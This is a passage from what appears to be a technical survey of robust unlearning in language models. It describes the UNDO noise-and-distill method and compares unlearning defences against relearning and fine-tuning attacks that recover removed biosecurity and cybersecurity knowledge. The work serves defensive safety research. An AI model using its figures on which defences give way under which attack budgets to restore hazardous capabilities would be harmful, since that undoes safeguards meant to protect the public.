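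Knowledge in the teacher's weights that never affects its outputs can't reach the student. How much this limits what the student learns depends on the teacher, though. If the teacher still gives the right answer a probability of 27% and each of three wrong ones about 24%, the student can copy that small preference. Lee and colleagues saw something similar in arithmetic. Their RMU teacher was poor, with 62% accuracy on retained problems and 6.8% on forgotten ones, and its student resisted relearning less well than the student of a better teacher.

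Training a student from random weights costs about as much as retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise like that used to initialise a new network, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a noise value of 0.20, a weight of 0.50 becomes $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.06 \times 0.20 = 0.212$. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has made one pass through the pretraining data.

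Damaging the student more made it more robust but increased the computation needed to repair it. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The saving may be smaller than it looks because Lee and colleagues compare training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. If the teacher is as large as the student, this adds roughly a third to the compute for each step, which would raise the range from 60–80% to about 80–107%.

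The bound on what the student can learn also disappears when the student starts from the teacher's weights. With $\beta = 0$, the damage only shrinks every weight by the same factor, which anyone could reverse by multiplying. All the hidden knowledge is still there when distillation begins, so any protection has to come from the repair, which may settle on different weights. Lee and colleagues found in experiments that shrinking alone can work well, but this is not guaranteed.

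The language and arithmetic tests compared UNDO with SAM, RepNoise and several ordinary methods after 40 and 500 steps of relearning. SAM and RepNoise had deteriorated badly by 500 steps, while UNDO stayed close to the filtered model.

The results on WMDP were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$. It slowed relearning in every configuration, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods reached a similar trade-off between forgetting and utility. They suspect that they didn't repair the model enough, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. So far, only small models built for the experiment have shown the robustness of a retrained model. The comparison also leaves out TAR, LAT and CIR.

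### The formulations side by side

The table shows the result for one representative of each formulation under the strongest attack for which this comparison has figures. Results in rows with the same letter in the last column come from the same model and attacks. A dash means the row's figures are comparable only with other results from the same study.

| Formulation | Attacker assumed | Strongest attack | Result | Utility cost | Source | Test |
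|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard objective (RMU) | None | 11 kinds, with fine-tuning for up to 50 steps | Biosecurity accuracy 26% → 57% (original 70%) | MMLU 64% → 59% | Che and colleagues | A |
| Cap on retain loss (BLADE) | None | One epoch on the forget set | Composite score on TOFU fell by 69% | Close to a retrained model before the attack | Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | – |
| Sharpness-aware (NPO + SAM) | Any small weight change | RTT for up to 100 epochs | Cybersecurity accuracy 57.7% (original 57.6%) | MMLU 2 points below NPO in a separate test | Xiao and colleagues; Fan and colleagues | B |
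| Plateau (BECON) | One short gradient step | 60 forget examples | UE 0.74 → 0.64 | Not reported for unlearning | Nguyen and colleagues | – |
| Simulated fine-tuning (TAR) | 64 steps of fine-tuning | Repeated runs with different seeds | Over 60% biosecurity accuracy in the best runs | MMLU 67.3% → 54.7% in the revised version | Qi and colleagues; Tamirisa and colleagues | – |
| Perturbed activations (RMU + LAT) | Bounded change to activations | 11 kinds, with fine-tuning for up to 50 steps | Biosecurity accuracy 32% → 64% (original 70%) | MMLU 64% → 60% | Che and colleagues | A |
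| Restricted directions (MLP Breaking + CIR + Minor Component Unlearning) | None | RTT for up to 100 epochs | Cybersecurity accuracy 31.6% (original 57.6%) | MMLU at most 0.8 points below the same method without the last part | Xiao and colleagues | B |
| Filtered pretraining data | None | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | More robust than circuit breaking | None found outside biology | *Deep Ignorance* | – |
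| Distillation with noise (UNDO) | None | 500 steps on forget data | Close to a filtered model in small-scale tests | MMLU 4.88% lower on Gemma-2-2B | Lee and colleagues | – |

Similar scores in different rows may not be comparable, because the attacks and models differ. BECON's UE of 0.64 is an accuracy of 36%, the same as TAR's after the best attack in Che and colleagues' tests. But BECON's score was measured after 15 updates on Zephyr-7B, and TAR's after an attack of up to 50 steps on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

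Rows that share a letter can still differ in more than the formulation. The two B rows are 26 points apart, but they also start from different forget losses. SAM did slightly better than Minor Component Unlearning on cybersecurity when both used MLP Breaking and CIR as the base.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use the same starting model, forget set, retain set and scoring program for every method. Researchers would save checkpoints throughout unlearning and compare those from different methods that have nearly equal utility and nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten subject. If a method never reached those levels, they would report that as its result.

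They would then vary the attack budget $B$ and record

$$R_m(B) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B)} A\big(a(\theta_m)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U\big(a(\theta_m)\big) \ge u.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model that method $m$ produced, $\mathcal{A}(B)$ is the set of attacks within the budget, $A$ is accuracy on the forgotten subject, and $u$ is the lowest utility at which the attacked model would still be useful. The reference would be a model that never saw the forget data, subjected to the same attacks.

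Suppose two methods both leave a model with 26% accuracy and the same MMLU score. These invented figures show what the attacks might recover:

| Attack steps | Method X | Method Y | Model that never saw the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 38% | 26% |
| 100 | 45% | 42% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 47% | 45% |

X looks better than Y at ten steps, but by 1,000 steps X is 17 points above the reference and Y is only two points above it. An attacker who runs 1,000 steps therefore gains almost nothing from Y's earlier training on the subject.

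Existing studies have used parts of this design. Xiao and colleagues matched initial forgetting and kept the loss on Wikipedia text similar, but only for one pair of methods and one type of attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned each attack and limited the damage it could do, but did not match the defended models' utility beforehand. Lee and colleagues come closest. They varied utility, measured recovery at several points and included a filtered model, but their full comparison covers only small models built for the purpose.

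Compute is one obstacle to doing all of this at a realistic scale. Eight methods, five budgets, 40 combinations of attack settings and three random seeds would require 4,800 attacks. Measuring recovery at all five budgets during a single long run would cut this to 960, although an attacker who planned to stop early might choose a different learning-rate schedule.
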